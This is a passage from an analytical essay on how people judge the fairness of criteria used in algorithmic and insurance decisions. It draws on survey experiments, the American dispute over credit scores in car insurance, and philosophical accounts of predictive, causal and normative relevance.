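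Fairness ratings change with how well a fact fits the decision. The rating for a speeding ticket drops by more than a point at the lender. Control and blame cannot explain this drop, because the driver is equally at fault whoever considers the ticket. General distrust of lenders cannot explain it either, because it should also have lowered the ratings for credit scores and income, which both rose by more than a point.

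Relevance is the most natural name for that fit, but it could also be something else. People may have ideas about who is entitled to see which information. Kiviat notes that most would balk at giving their credit history to their doctor and their medical history to their mortgage broker. People may also find a practice fair because they are used to it. They expect a lender to ask about income, but fewer probably know that American car insurers often use credit scores.

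The market makes little difference for the five facts at the bottom of the table. Groceries and websites may seem irrelevant to both decisions. Perceived irrelevance is a less convincing explanation for race and sex, because people can reject their use even when they accept that the correlation exists.

Kiviat's respondents rated groceries, browsing and social media as low as race and sex. This also counts against some sociologists' prediction that people would accept "behavioural" data, meaning data about what customers do, because customers can choose what they do. Ratings differed even for data from a single device in the car. Half of the respondents thought it fair for an insurer to consider how hard a person brakes, accelerates and turns, but only about 30 per cent thought it fair to consider where or when the person drives. The device monitors the driver in all three cases, so an objection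 to monitoring would not explain the gap.

Opinion on the driving device was also sharply divided. About 20 per cent of respondents called the data on braking and turning very fair to use, and 19 per cent called it very unfair. An average near the midpoint can hide such strong and opposite views. Similarly, in the Dutch research, respondents mostly agreed about the criteria they found illogical and disagreed more about the logical ones.

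### Morally mixed categories

Kiviat also asked people to explain some of their ratings in their own words. Those who had rated a use of data as fair mostly said that the data had something to do with claims or repayment. Some accepted the statistical link as enough, but far more gave a reason why the link should exist. Some reasoned that the situations are alike, so a person who pays the television bill on time will probably repay a loan on time. Others appealed to character, like the respondent who thought that people who are responsible with credit are more likely to be responsible drivers.

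People can see a link between facts that have little else in common if they think both reflect a person's character. A lender's use of speeding tickets makes sense to someone who believes that reckless people drive too fast and also neglect their debts. Kiviat calls this connection more of a stretch but still thinkable, which is consistent with the finding that a third of respondents considered the practice fair.

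People who had rated a use of data as unfair often said that it was irrelevant. Some denied that the correlation existed, and others couldn't see the logic of it. One wrote that a missed credit card payment had no effect on how safely they drove. But according to Kiviat, people more often objected that the data lumped together customers who deserved different treatment.

Her main example is the number of times a person has moved house. A tenant may move because of an eviction, but people also move for a better job, to be near family, to go to college or because the army transfers them. The data show only the number of addresses. Kiviat calls such data morally heterogeneous, or morally mixed, meaning that they put blameworthy and blameless people in the same category. Respondents also pointed out that medical bills can ruin a credit score, a former spouse can pay the childcare bill late, and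 a freezing winter can make heating unaffordable.

A person can make this objection while accepting everything the lender says. Suppose people who move often do repay less reliably, because some of them are running away from debts. Anyone can follow that explanation, so the criterion no longer seems irrelevant. But a soldier who moves every year on the army's orders still pays a higher interest rate because of the people who are running away.

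Kiviat thinks respondents objected to certain groupings rather than to being judged by a group average in general, and she supports this with the data from the driving device. Hard braking and sharp turns also group different people together, since a careful driver may brake hard to avoid a child. Respondents seldom mentioned this problem, but they often raised it when the insurer looked at the time of day. "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer," one of them wrote, adding that the two should not be judged alike. So whether people accepted a group depended on how many innocent members they could imagine.

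Kiviat's evidence that this complaint outweighs irrelevance is weaker than her evidence that both exist. She gives no counts for either, and her choice of questions favoured mixed categories. Each respondent explained three ratings. Two were always about the number of past addresses, once for the insurer and once for the lender, and the third was about one of six other types of data, such as credit scores or the time of day a person drives. Two-thirds of the explanations were therefore about moving house, which people do for both good and bad reasons. She asked nobody to explain a rating for zip codes, websites or groceries, where complaints about irrelevance seem much more likely.

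Her list would have been more useful if it had included the letter after a house number. Neither that letter nor the colour of a car is obviously a morally mixed category, because nobody can think of the bad behaviour it is supposed to reveal. Yet both were among the criteria that Dutch respondents liked least, so people evidently don't need to picture innocent and guilty members of a group before they object to a criterion.

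Kiviat's account of the ratings allows for both complaints. About three-quarters of respondents called it unfair for a car insurer to use grocery purchases, and she argues that this is because people know of no story connecting shopping with car accidents. When a lender used the number of past addresses, 36 per cent called it fair and 37 per cent unfair. In her account, people disagree because they know two stories, one about a person dodging debts and one about a person climbing the career ladder. Irrelevance would then explain the criteria that a large majority rejects, such as groceries, and moral mixing would explain the criteria that divide people. This is plausible, but she inferred the first part from the ratings, since she had no written answers about groceries.

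Policymakers raised both complaints in the earlier American debate about credit scores in car insurance, which Kiviat had also studied.

### School grades and the decision to grant bail

In an earlier study, *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues measured the effect of relevance alongside that of other properties. They asked 576 Americans about COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. COMPAS uses a long questionnaire that covers the current charge and earlier offences, but also school grades, crime in the neighbourhood and whether the defendant often feels left out.

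Participants rated how fair it was to use each of ten such types of information in deciding whether to release a defendant on bail. They also rated each type on eight properties, including whether it was relevant to the decision, whether it could be assessed reliably, whether it was private, whether people could change it by choice, and whether it could cause a defendant to breach bail. Two others concerned discrimination against legally protected groups.

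The researchers recruited 196 of the participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and report this group's answers in most detail. In this group, 95 per cent thought it fair to use the current charge, and 71 per cent thought it unfair to use education and behaviour at school. Using the safety of the defendant's neighbourhood, the closest thing on the list to a postal code, seemed unfair to 64 per cent. A majority rejected five of the ten types, although none of the ten was race, gender or another protected characteristic.

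Relevance had by far the strongest effect on these judgements. With the other properties held constant, each extra point on the seven-point relevance scale multiplied the odds of a "fair" rating by 2.47, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 71 per cent. An extra point for how far the criterion causes the outcome multiplied the odds by 1.29 (from 50 to 56 per cent), and an extra point for how far it is a matter of choice multiplied them by 1.18 (from 50 to 54 per cent). The two properties related to discrimination had no statistically significant effect.

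This is better evidence than the Dutch regressions because the model uses separate judgements about separate facts and allows for some people being more generous than others. The researchers also ran a pilot that asked about the eight properties without mentioning fairness, and the ratings were much the same. So asking about fairness did not noticeably raise or lower the relevance ratings overall.

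It is unclear what participants meant by relevance. They rated the statement that the information "is relevant for making this decision". Someone who believes that bad grades predict crime, but that a judge should not jail people over them, could reasonably disagree with it. That person understands relevance in a normative sense, as being a good reason for the decision. The model already has separate terms for causing the outcome and for reliability, so what remains in the relevance rating may largely be this normative sense. If so, the strong effect means that people find it fair to use facts they consider good reasons, which is nearly true by definition.

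The same doubt applies to a hopeful conclusion by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues. A single simple model correctly predicted about 88 per cent of the Mechanical Turk workers' fairness judgements from their ratings of the eight properties. They conclude that people reason about fairness in similar ways and disagree mostly about the facts, such as whether something causes crime. If so, more data might settle many of the disputes. Data can settle whether grades predict crime, but the relevance ratings may also reflect disagreement about whether grades are a proper reason for keeping someone in jail, which data cannot settle.

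People may also expect stricter standards for a bail hearing, where a person who loses goes to jail, than for the price of car insurance. The researchers do not expect the same odds ratios in other settings.

### Other groups and other countries

People seem to agree more on how criteria rank than on how fair the criteria are overall. Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, asked 329 Americans about eight facts that a program might use in bail decisions, including prior offences, age and race. Left-leaning participants generally rated each fact as less fair than right-leaning participants did, but people across the political spectrum ranked the facts in a consistent order.

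The same paper summarises Albach and Wright's (2021) *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, which extended the 2018 study to other decisions. It covered six areas, including bail, insurance rates and loans, and found that people's judgements were mostly consistent across them, with few differences by gender, race or education. This consistency can be reconciled with Kiviat's result for speeding tickets if people apply the same standard everywhere but get different results. Someone who always insists on relevant facts may find a speeding ticket relevant to car insurance but not to a loan.

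The review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke et al., 2021) found six studies on the kinds of information an algorithm uses. In the studies it cites on this point, people rated facts directly related to the decision as the fairest and unrelated facts as the most unfair. One of these studies is by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, so the review adds less support than six independent studies would.

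Nearly all of this evidence comes from a small part of the world. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), another review, repeats a 2022 observation that data on how citizens perceive the fairness of algorithms came almost exclusively from Western democracies. If people judge a fact by the stories they know about it, as Kiviat argues, answers are likely to differ elsewhere. Frequent moves should look different in a country where few people move for work, and a credit score should mean little where hardly anyone has one. Even the Dutch and American scores are only loosely comparable. Postal codes scored 0.86 below the midpoint in the Netherlands, and zip codes scored 0.42 below it in the United States. But the Americans had read that the data predict claims, the answer scales had different labels, and an American zip code usually covers a much larger area than a full Dutch postcode.

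### Testing relevance against accuracy

In the Dutch survey and the 2018 COMPAS study, people rated logic or relevance as well as fairness, so it is hard to tell which judgement came first. An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning features at random. In *Humans versus machines*, Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022) took a similar approach, using vignettes, which are short invented cases whose details the researchers vary. They varied the context and design of automated decisions, and people judged decisions led or assisted by a human as fairer than fully automated ones.

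A more recent experiment separates accuracy from other features of a decision. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather have evaluate them. The researchers randomly varied six features, including who makes the decision, whether a rejected applicant can appeal to a human, and whether the system wrongly rejects 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants.

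The right to appeal raised a system's chance of being chosen by about 16 percentage points on average, and this effect stayed nearly constant as the error rate rose. If people valued an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, the effect should have grown. Involving a human in the decision added about 27 points, roughly as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent. The job applicants were evidently willing to accept a good deal less accuracy in return for an appeal or human involvement. This is a problem for insurers who defend a criterion solely because it is predictive, although people might want different things from an employer than from an insurer.

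Wang and colleagues did not vary the facts that the hiring systems used, so their applicants could not choose between systems based on relevance. Researchers could use the same design to test relevance by offering people a choice between two car insurers, one that uses house numbers and one that uses past accidents, and randomly varying how often each insurer puts careful drivers in an expensive risk class. The choices would still be hypothetical, and people may buy differently from how they answer. But if many respondents preferred the insurer that uses past accidents even when it misclassified more careful drivers, researchers could measure how many additional errors people would accept for a more relevant criterion.

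## Does explaining the statistical link make the decision seem fair?

American car insurers have had to deal with this question in public since the 1990s, because most of them charge more to drivers with poor credit scores. A credit score predicts how reliably a person will repay loans, and at first seems to have little to do with driving. Before she ran her survey, Kiviat studied the dispute in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), using more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings, much of it from hearings and regulators' meetings.

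Regulators learned of the scores from insurers' routine price filings and from customers, some of whose premiums had doubled. The inquiries that followed included five congressional hearings, at least 17 full state investigations and four reviews by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their work.

At first, regulators doubted that credit history was correlated with insurance losses. In 1995, a lawyer from the Texas office that represents insurance customers told the NAIC that he knew of no convincing study showing a link. The scoring companies treated their models as trade secrets, so most regulators accepted that low scores predict claims only after several years of studies and visits.

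Under actuarial fairness, the usual standard in American insurance law, evidence that the scores predicted claims should have settled the matter. But regulators also asked why the scores predicted claims. Insurers saw no need to answer. An Allstate attorney told Congress in 2003 that the company used the scores because they predicted losses and did not rely on any explanation of why.

### Two stories about one correlation

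Insurers suggested that carelessness explains the link, since it leads to both unpaid bills and accidents. At a Michigan hearing in 2002, an insurance executive said that people who show no responsibility in repaying debts probably also drive through stop signs and red lights.

Several policymakers explained the link differently. At a 2009 hearing of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, Jay Bradford, the insurance commissioner of Arkansas, said that people with higher incomes choose higher deductibles (the part of a loss that the customer pays) and that their brokers advise them not to claim for $400 to $700 of damage. Someone on the minimum wage, he said, can't afford the repair and has to claim.

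| | Carelessness | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| Why the score is low | The person neglects bills | The person can't always pay bills |
| Why there are more claims | The person drives less carefully | The person can't absorb small losses |
| Does a low score predict more accidents? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Did policymakers think a higher price was deserved? | Generally yes | Often no |

The second explanation depends on the difference between having an accident and filing a claim. Insurers' data show claims, and many accidents never lead to one. At a House hearing in 2010, Congressman Al Green of Texas repeatedly asked witnesses whether a credit score predicts accidents. They kept answering that it predicts claims, until one witness said he had seen no study showing that it predicts accidents.

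An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 1,000 drivers have savings and 1,000 have none, and 100 drivers in each group have an accident in a given year. In each group, half the accidents cause $600 of damage and half cause $4,000. Every policy has a $250 deductible. Everyone claims for the large accidents, but for the small ones, 90% of drivers without savings claim, compared with 20% of drivers with savings. Drivers without savings then file 95 claims and drivers with savings file 60, although both groups have the same number of accidents of each size.

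That is 58 per cent more claims, but the insurer's costs are only 6 per cent higher ($203,250 compared with $191,000) because the extra claims are small. If four in five accidents were small, the costs would be 24 per cent higher. So the income explanation can account for a large price difference only if small claims make up a substantial share of an insurer's costs. A regulator could test this explanation by looking only at large claims, which nearly everyone files. If drivers with low scores also filed more large claims, their reluctance to pay for small repairs couldn't be the whole explanation.

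The same correlation could arise because people are careless or because they earn little. Under actuarial fairness, the price is the same in both cases, since the insurer expects the same costs. The policymakers in Kiviat's study also cared about blame, and they used the causal explanation to decide whether the price punished someone for a fault. Most accepted that careless people might deserve to pay more, but many did not accept this for people who earned little.

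They also asked why people had low scores, and the answers often weakened the insurers' case. Illness, divorce and job loss can all ruin a person's credit. Some models raised the risk score when a lender had failed to report how much a customer owed, even though that was not the customer's fault. A Michigan legislator complained that his grandparents would have to pay more because they had always paid in cash and had little credit history.

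Policymakers therefore wrote exceptions into law. Twenty-nine states adopted all or part of a model law that lists circumstances in which insurers should make allowances for a low score, including serious illness, identity theft, divorce and military deployment overseas. Some people choose to divorce or to join the army, and Kiviat concludes that policymakers wanted to protect people whose choices they considered justified, as well as people who had no choice.

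### The insurers' reply

Michael Miller, an actuary who had co-written an influential industry-funded report on credit scores, gave the insurers' best answer at a Florida hearing in 2009. He agreed that credit scores do not cause accidents, but said the same of every other fact that insurers use, including past accidents and old speeding tickets. Insurers use these facts because they predict losses. Miller thought that nobody could know why any of them did, and said that if insurers had to prove the reason for a correlation, "every risk factor would fail that test".

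In March 2020, NAMIC, an association of insurers, made a legal argument in *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking* against an NAIC draft that told regulators to ask for a causal understanding of each fact in a pricing model. NAMIC argued that courts judge a fact by its predictive accuracy, that the line between causal and non-causal facts is ambiguous, and that more accurate prices let safer drivers pay less. It thought that if the public wants to exclude a fact that predicts losses, legislatures rather than regulators should make that decision.

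Miller's argument is a good answer to a demand for proof, because an insurer can't run an experiment in which it gives people bad credit and counts their accidents. But he went too far in saying that causes are unknowable for every factor. Researchers eventually established that smoking causes lung cancer, even though the statistician Ronald Fisher had raised a similar objection in 1958. Barry and Charpentier recall that Fisher suggested a person's genes might both incline them to smoke and give them lung cancer, which would make smoking only a proxy. The dispute helped keep smoking out of insurers' mortality tables until the 1980s.

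According to Kiviat, most policymakers asked whether the scores were "relevant" or "logical", and whether the results were "plausible" or made "common sense", rather than asking for proof. They wanted an explanation of the link that a person could follow. Past accidents easily meet that standard because, although they may not cause the next accident, they can be a sign of inattentive driving, which does. A birth month would fail it. Since the standard allows some facts and excludes others, Miller's objection doesn't apply to it.

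NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models*, which regulators adopted later in 2020, supports this reading. It defines a "rational explanation" as a "plausible narrative" that connects a fact with circumstances or behaviour that contribute to losses, in terms an educated layperson can readily understand. It expressly does not require "strict proof of causality". The explanation should give enough confidence that the fact is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary", and it should help a regulator answer a consumer who challenges a price. The paper is guidance and does not change state law, but a draft manual from NAIC (2025) states that it initially guided the staff who help states review pricing models.

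However, requiring a plausible narrative can't settle whether credit scores are fair, because an insurer could explain the statistical link by carelessness and a critic could explain it just as plausibly by low income. The requirement might rule out birth months, but it doesn't resolve the dispute about blame.

The critics' position has a similar difficulty. The Consumer Federation of America's *Auto Insurance* sums up two of their objections: correlation is not causation, and the scores disadvantage people whose economic circumstances have lowered their credit. The second objection relies on a causal explanation for low scores. An insurer could accept that explanation and still point out that it doesn't explain the link between scores and insurance claims.

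### Evidence for the two stories

Insurers have since tried to show that drivers with low scores drive differently. Hartwig and Gordon (2021), in *Behavioral Validation of Auto Insurance Rating Variables*, used data from devices that recorded volunteers' driving over billions of miles between January 2017 and June 2019. Drivers with the lowest insurance scores (credit scores adapted to predict claims) braked hard more often and cost about 28 per cent more to insure than drivers overall.

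This is useful evidence because the device records hard braking whether or not the driver files a claim, which suggests that the scores reflect more than a willingness to claim for small losses. It is weaker evidence of carelessness, because drivers with low scores may more often live in cities or commute at busy times, and brake hard because other cars keep stopping in front of them. Hartwig and Gordon also found that people in the most densely populated areas braked hard about 10 per cent more often than average, which city traffic could explain. Gordon also worked for the insurers' trade association that published the paper, whose stated aim was to improve public understanding of why such facts predict losses.

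Morris, Schwarcz and Teitelbaum (2016), in *Do Credit-Based Insurance Scores Proxy for Income in Predicting Auto Claim Risk?*, tested more directly whether these scores predict claims because they reflect income. They studied households that had bought both car and home insurance from one American company, and measured income in two ways, by the neighbourhood's median income and by the home's insured value. They found that the score did not act as a proxy for income in a standard model of car claims.

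That counts against the simplest version of the income explanation, but the study's measures don't quite capture what Bradford meant. A person can own a valuable house and still have no savings for a repair. The study also left out households without a home policy from the same insurer, and the drivers least able to afford a loss are probably overrepresented among them.

Even the carelessness explanation may not justify as much blame as insurers would like. Claims Journal (2007) reported that Linda Golden, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, suggested that biochemistry influences personality, which influences risk-taking, which affects credit scores. If so, a low score would predict risky driving, as insurers say, but the driver would be less obviously at fault. A policymaker who accepted higher prices for careless people might hesitate if the carelessness had a biological cause,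 even though the claims data would be the same.

The evidence so far suggests that credit scores predict something about driving and aren't simply a proxy for income. Many policymakers wanted to know whether drivers with low scores are to blame for their higher costs, but the evidence does not establish that they are.

### What happens when researchers supply the explanation

The hearings can't show whether the causal stories changed anyone's mind. A commissioner who already wanted cheaper insurance for poor drivers had a reason to prefer the income story, and Kiviat acknowledges that public debates may not reveal people's motives. An experiment can test whether explanations change minds because researchers decide who gets which one.

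Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, used invented decisions about loans, promotions, car insurance and other matters. In one insurance case, Sarah is 35, has driven for 17 years and has had one accident, which was not her fault. A sensor shows that she drives about 800 miles a month, a fifth of them at night, and breaks the speed limit about once every two months. A computer model denies her the cheapest premium.

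The researchers wrote four kinds of explanation. One shows how much each fact counted for or against the person, and another describes what would have had to be different for a better result. A third gives statistics about people in the same demographic groups. The last describes a similar past customer, in Sarah's case Claire, who drove about as much, occasionally broke the speed limit and had an accident the following year.

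In an online experiment, 325 British participants each saw 12 cases with one kind of explanation throughout, or with none. They rated whether they understood the process, whether the factors were appropriate, whether the process was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome. The kind of explanation mostly made no significant difference, with a few exceptions that included ratings of how fair the process was in the loan cases. The reported statistics fit a comparison of four groups, so they seem to compare the explanations with one another and can't show whether any explanation was better than none.

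Another 65 people saw all four kinds of explanation for the same person, as if four lenders or insurers had each turned her down. This time, the explanation based on a similar customer made the process seem less fair than the one describing what would have to change. This fits the researchers' 19 interviews, in which participants objected that one person's failure is no reason to expect another's. One participant approved of a loan refusal because it told the applicant how he could succeed next time.

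Understanding a decision correlated moderately with finding it fair (0.40, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Finding the factors appropriate correlated more strongly with finding the process fair (0.60). Binns and colleagues suggest that people may have firm views about which facts a model should use, and that these views outweigh how the model is explained. One participant called a decision "not fair at all really", but understandable from the company's point of view.

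The experiment doesn't really test the explanations that American policymakers asked for. None of its four kinds of explanation covers why a fact is linked to the outcome. Sarah learns that someone like her had an accident, but not why night driving might be dangerous. She probably doesn't need to be told, since everything in her file except her age concerns driving. An experiment on irrelevance would need to include something like her house number and explain the link to only some participants.

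In the pilot for *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), which concerned loan decisions, people's average rating of the information they received rose from 2.79 to 3.33 to 3.92 across three conditions. Their average rating of the procedure's fairness also rose, from 3.28 to 3.40 to 3.91. But when one explanation said that the property's location had affected the decision, some people objected. "It shouldn't matter where the property is located," one wrote. The explanation had shown that person how the criterion affected the decision, and they objected to it for that reason.

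Reviews of this research report similarly mixed results. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues note that some researchers found a positive link between explainability and perceived fairness, while others found that the link depended on the type of explanation. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* reports that explanations raised perceived fairness when they showed an equal distribution and lowered it when they showed an unequal one. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which explanations significantly narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between human and automated decisions. Explanations may therefore ease a general distrust of computers even if they do little to make a particular criterion seem fair.

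Telling people that a decision process is unjust can have little effect on how fair they think it is. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), researchers told some participants that hiring decisions are unjust to marginalised groups. This lowered ratings of the fairness of hiring procedures by about 0.29 points, a small effect, and did not change fairness ratings of hiring's outcomes or of hiring overall. On average, participants already considered hiring unfair, so many of them may have learned nothing new from the statement.

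An explanation can also make a decision fairer even if the person affected never sees it. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which 48 people made parole decisions, sometimes with a computer's recommendation and sometimes with added information about bias. As the title indicates, the added information made their decisions fairer. The participants acted as the parole board, so the experiment did not test how a prisoner would feel about the explanation. Similarly, an insurer's staff might drop a criterion after learning what it stands for, and the customer would notice only a lower price.

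### Correcting a mistake or revealing a bad reason

These results are easier to reconcile if we ask what the person learns from the explanation. Sometimes a customer mistakenly thinks a criterion is irrelevant, like the car owner who doesn't know that her car's colour makes it hard to see. Telling her this answers her original complaint, though she may still dislike the price.

At other times, the explanation reveals a reason that the customer rejects. A borrower whose credit record lacks information may assume that the insurer has found something bad about him. If he learns that he is paying more because a bank failed to report his balance, the price will seem less fair. The same applies to the Dutch life insurance customer who pays more because her neighbours are poor. In such cases, perceived fairness drops because the customer has understood the explanation.

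If a company judges explanations by how fair they make its decisions seem, it will therefore tend to choose the wrong ones. It could get higher ratings by telling customers about careless drivers and leaving out the missing data. Binns and colleagues raise the related worry that explanations can make a decision seem more just by exploiting cognitive biases.

The same explanation can also make the decision seem fairer to one customer and less fair to another. Suppose the insurer tells drivers at lettered addresses that it charges them more because fewer of them have a garage. The letter no longer seems irrelevant to any of them. A driver who parks on the street may accept the surcharge, but her neighbour with a garage learns that she is paying for a risk she doesn't have, and she can object that the insurer never asked where she parks.

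## What makes a ground relevant to a decision?

Two people can disagree about whether a house number is relevant to car insurance and both be right, because "relevant" has several meanings. A fact has predictive relevance if knowing it improves the forecast. It has causal relevance if it helps cause the outcome being forecast. It has normative relevance if it is a good reason for treating the person better or worse in this decision. An insurer that calls the letter after a house number relevant usually means that the letter predicts claims. The man at 83A may object that the letter doesn't cause accidents, or that it is a bad reason for charging him €105 more.

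### A letter and an accident

It helps to compare the letter with a fact that hardly anyone would call irrelevant, such as an accident last year. Both can improve a forecast. In the parking example, the letter predicted claims until the insurer asked where people parked, so whether a fact has predictive relevance depends on what else the insurer knows. If *K* stands for everything already in the file, another fact *F* has predictive relevance when

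*P(claim | F and K) ≠ P(claim | K)*

or in words, when adding *F* changes the estimated chance of a claim.

A past accident also helps predict future ones because it indicates carelessness. Suppose an insurer has 500 careful drivers, who each have a 4 per cent chance of an accident in any year, and 500 careless drivers, who each have a 12 per cent chance, but cannot tell them apart. Last year, 20 of the careful drivers and 60 of the careless ones had an accident. This year, the insurer should expect accidents from 10 per cent of those 80 drivers and from 7.8 per cent of the other 920. If it knew which drivers were careless, last year's accidents would not improve the forecast.

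The letter has no causal relevance. If the council renumbered 83A as 85, the man who lives there would be exactly as likely to have an accident as before. But last year's accident doesn't cause next year's either. A careless driver who happened to get through last year unharmed is as dangerous as one who didn't, and a crash may even make someone drive better. In both cases, the recorded fact and the next claim share a cause:

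*careless driving → last year's accident, and careless driving → next year's claim*

*house split into flats → letter in the address, and house split into flats → parking on the street → next year's claim*

So causal relevance, taken strictly, can't explain why the accident seems a better ground than the letter. The accident results from how a person drives, while the letter results from how somebody once divided a building. Many people would think that how someone drives is the better reason to charge them more, and this is a judgement about normative relevance.

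Even an accident is an imperfect reason to charge a driver more. Of the 80 drivers who had one, 20 were careful but unlucky, and they pay the same surcharge as the other 60. In real life, some would also have been hit by someone else. A fact can therefore be a good reason to charge a group more but a poor reason to charge a particular member more.

A fact can also help to cause a loss without being an acceptable reason for a higher price. Barry and Charpentier give the example of insurance against natural catastrophes. Living on a flood plain clearly contributes to flood damage, but people disagree about whether it is fair to charge for this. Some think it is fair because residents chose to live there, while others reply that poorer people can only afford the cheaper, riskier areas.

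Barry and Charpentier sort historical objections to insurers' risk classes in much the same way. Some classes don't reflect the risk at all, because of a mistake or prejudice. Others reflect a real correlation that people know is not causal. Still others reflect a cause, but using it is unacceptable for another reason, as with genetic data in health insurance. A correlation can easily be mistaken for a cause. In 1896, for example, Frederick Hoffman published a book, supported by the insurer Prudential, showing that black Americans died earlier than white Americans. He concluded that race itself was the cause, where others would have looked at how people lived. Even if his figures were accurate, they didn't support that conclusion.

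### Star signs, pit bulls and sports cars

Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, defended the use of generalisations in his book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*. According to the Harvard Gazette (2003), he distinguishes traits that demonstrably predict behaviour from traits whose connection with it is spurious. "Capricorns are self-confident" is his example of a spurious generalisation, and the danger of pit bulls is an example of a sound one. Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004) reports that pit bulls accounted for 20 of the 28 recorded deaths from dog bites in the United States between 1983 and 1987, although they made up only 1 per cent of American dogs.

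Pit bulls killed people at about 250 times the rate of other dogs, but this amounted to only four deaths a year in the whole country, so nearly every pit bull killed nobody. A generalisation can be statistically sound even though it is false of almost every member of the group, and Schauer accepts this when it puts him at a disadvantage. He told Harvard Magazine that if he buys a sports car, his insurer will assume he takes risks as most sports-car owners do, although he does not and could prove it. He regards this as a normal part of insurance, since no rule can account for every difference among the cases it covers.

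By Schauer's standard, the house-number letter is acceptable if it really predicts claims, and so is a star sign, which is only a range of birth dates. If people born between 22 December and 19 January filed more claims year after year, a surcharge for Capricorns would rest on a sound generalisation, even if nobody could explain the pattern. Many customers would surely still find it absurd. Schauer's contrast is a good test of predictive relevance and rules out a lot of prejudice, but someone who calls a birth date irrelevant may be asking for more than a reliable correlation.

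Schauer also warns that people can overuse even a sound generalisation when it relies on a trait that is easy to see. He thinks this partly explains the overuse of race and ethnicity in airport security. In his example, flight attendants after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had much more reason to fear a paroled explosives expert who belonged to a militia and had paid cash for a one-way ticket, but nobody can recognise such a person by sight. Similarly, an insurer that has an address on every application form may give it more weight than it would if attentiveness or parking habits were as easy to record.

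### Proxies and true variables

Insurance scholars raised a similar worry in the 1970s. As Barry and Charpentier recount, Works (1977) contrasted proxy variables with the "true variables" of risk. In his view, an underwriter (who decides whom to insure and on what terms) mainly wants to know what kind of person the customer is. Solid information about a customer's attitudes and values is expensive, so underwriters use "cheap screening indicators" instead. Works feared that this would invite prejudice and amateur psychology, and he noted that even general underwriting textbooks contained descriptions of ethnic and occupational groups that would offend people if stated in public.

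By this distinction, the problem with the letter is that it is a proxy for the true variable, which is where the car is parked. But most facts that look like true variables are themselves proxies for something else. In the American lawsuits over gender, the plaintiffs treated mileage as the true variable, but mileage is a proxy for the number of dangerous situations a driver meets. Driving 10,000 kilometres on an empty motorway does not carry the same risk as driving 10,000 kilometres in a city centre. Parking on the street is also a proxy, for the number of vehicles that pass close to the car.

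An insurer can't observe attitudes and values, which Works considered the true variables, so it would have to guess them from something else to base prices on them. This would bring back the amateur psychology that he wanted to avoid. American insurers made such a guess about character when they explained low credit scores by carelessness.

It is therefore more useful to ask whether another fact is closer to the cause of a claim than the one the insurer uses, and whether the insurer could obtain it. Parking is closer than the letter, and the insurer could ask about it. For a past accident, the closer fact would be how attentively the person drives, which is hard to learn without putting a tracker in the car. So the man at 83A has a better argument against the letter than a driver would have against the use of an accident record, and he can make it without finding the ultimate cause of a claim.

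### What is the decision for?

Philosophers have often treated a ground as normatively relevant to a decision if it serves the decision's purpose. Eyesight is relevant to choosing a pilot and hair colour is not, because the purpose is to get the plane safely to its destination.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams's influential essay "The Idea of Equality", reprinted in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), starts from the principle that there must be some general reason for every difference in how people are treated. This principle is too weak because it would allow a government to treat black people worse simply for being black, as long as it did so consistently. Williams thinks such a policy is not a moral principle at all, and compares it to a mad ruler's decision to execute everyone whose name contains three Rs.

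People who discriminate rarely talk like that ruler. Williams observes that if they give reasons, they claim that skin colour goes with something else, such as stupidity or irresponsibility, which could at least be relevant. The claim is usually false, and often they don't believe it themselves, but by making it they concede that colour alone is no reason. An insurer that charges people more for having a letter in their house number makes the same concession, because it justifies the higher price by saying that they have more accidents. If that is true, the insurer has a much better defence than the people Williams had in mind.

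Williams then strengthens the principle by requiring that reasons be relevant and that they actually govern what happens. His main example is medical care, for which he takes the proper ground to be ill health. When only those who can pay get treated, the sick poor and the sick rich have the same need but receive different treatment, which Williams calls irrational. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare break his argument into steps. Our reasons for distributing a good should reflect our reasons for providing it. We provide medical care because people are ill, so we should distribute it according to illness.

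The notes also suggest that medical need is only one reason for providing care, a point they trace partly to the American philosopher Robert Nozick. Doctors also treat patients to earn a living. According to notes from Pomona College, Nozick's criticism was that Williams ignored production, since someone has to supply the good and that person has rights too. The objection is even stronger for car insurance, which private firms sell for profit, than for medicine.

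Williams thought that people could dispute the purpose of a good, and he allowed more room for dispute over goods that people earn than over goods that people need. His example is expensive British private schools. A critic says that places should go to bright children rather than rich ones. A defender may answer that such schools exist to maintain a tradition of leadership, and that the children of former pupils are best suited to carry it on. Williams points out that they are now disagreeing about what the education is for. He adds that this disagreement is limited because an education can rationally serve only so many purposes.

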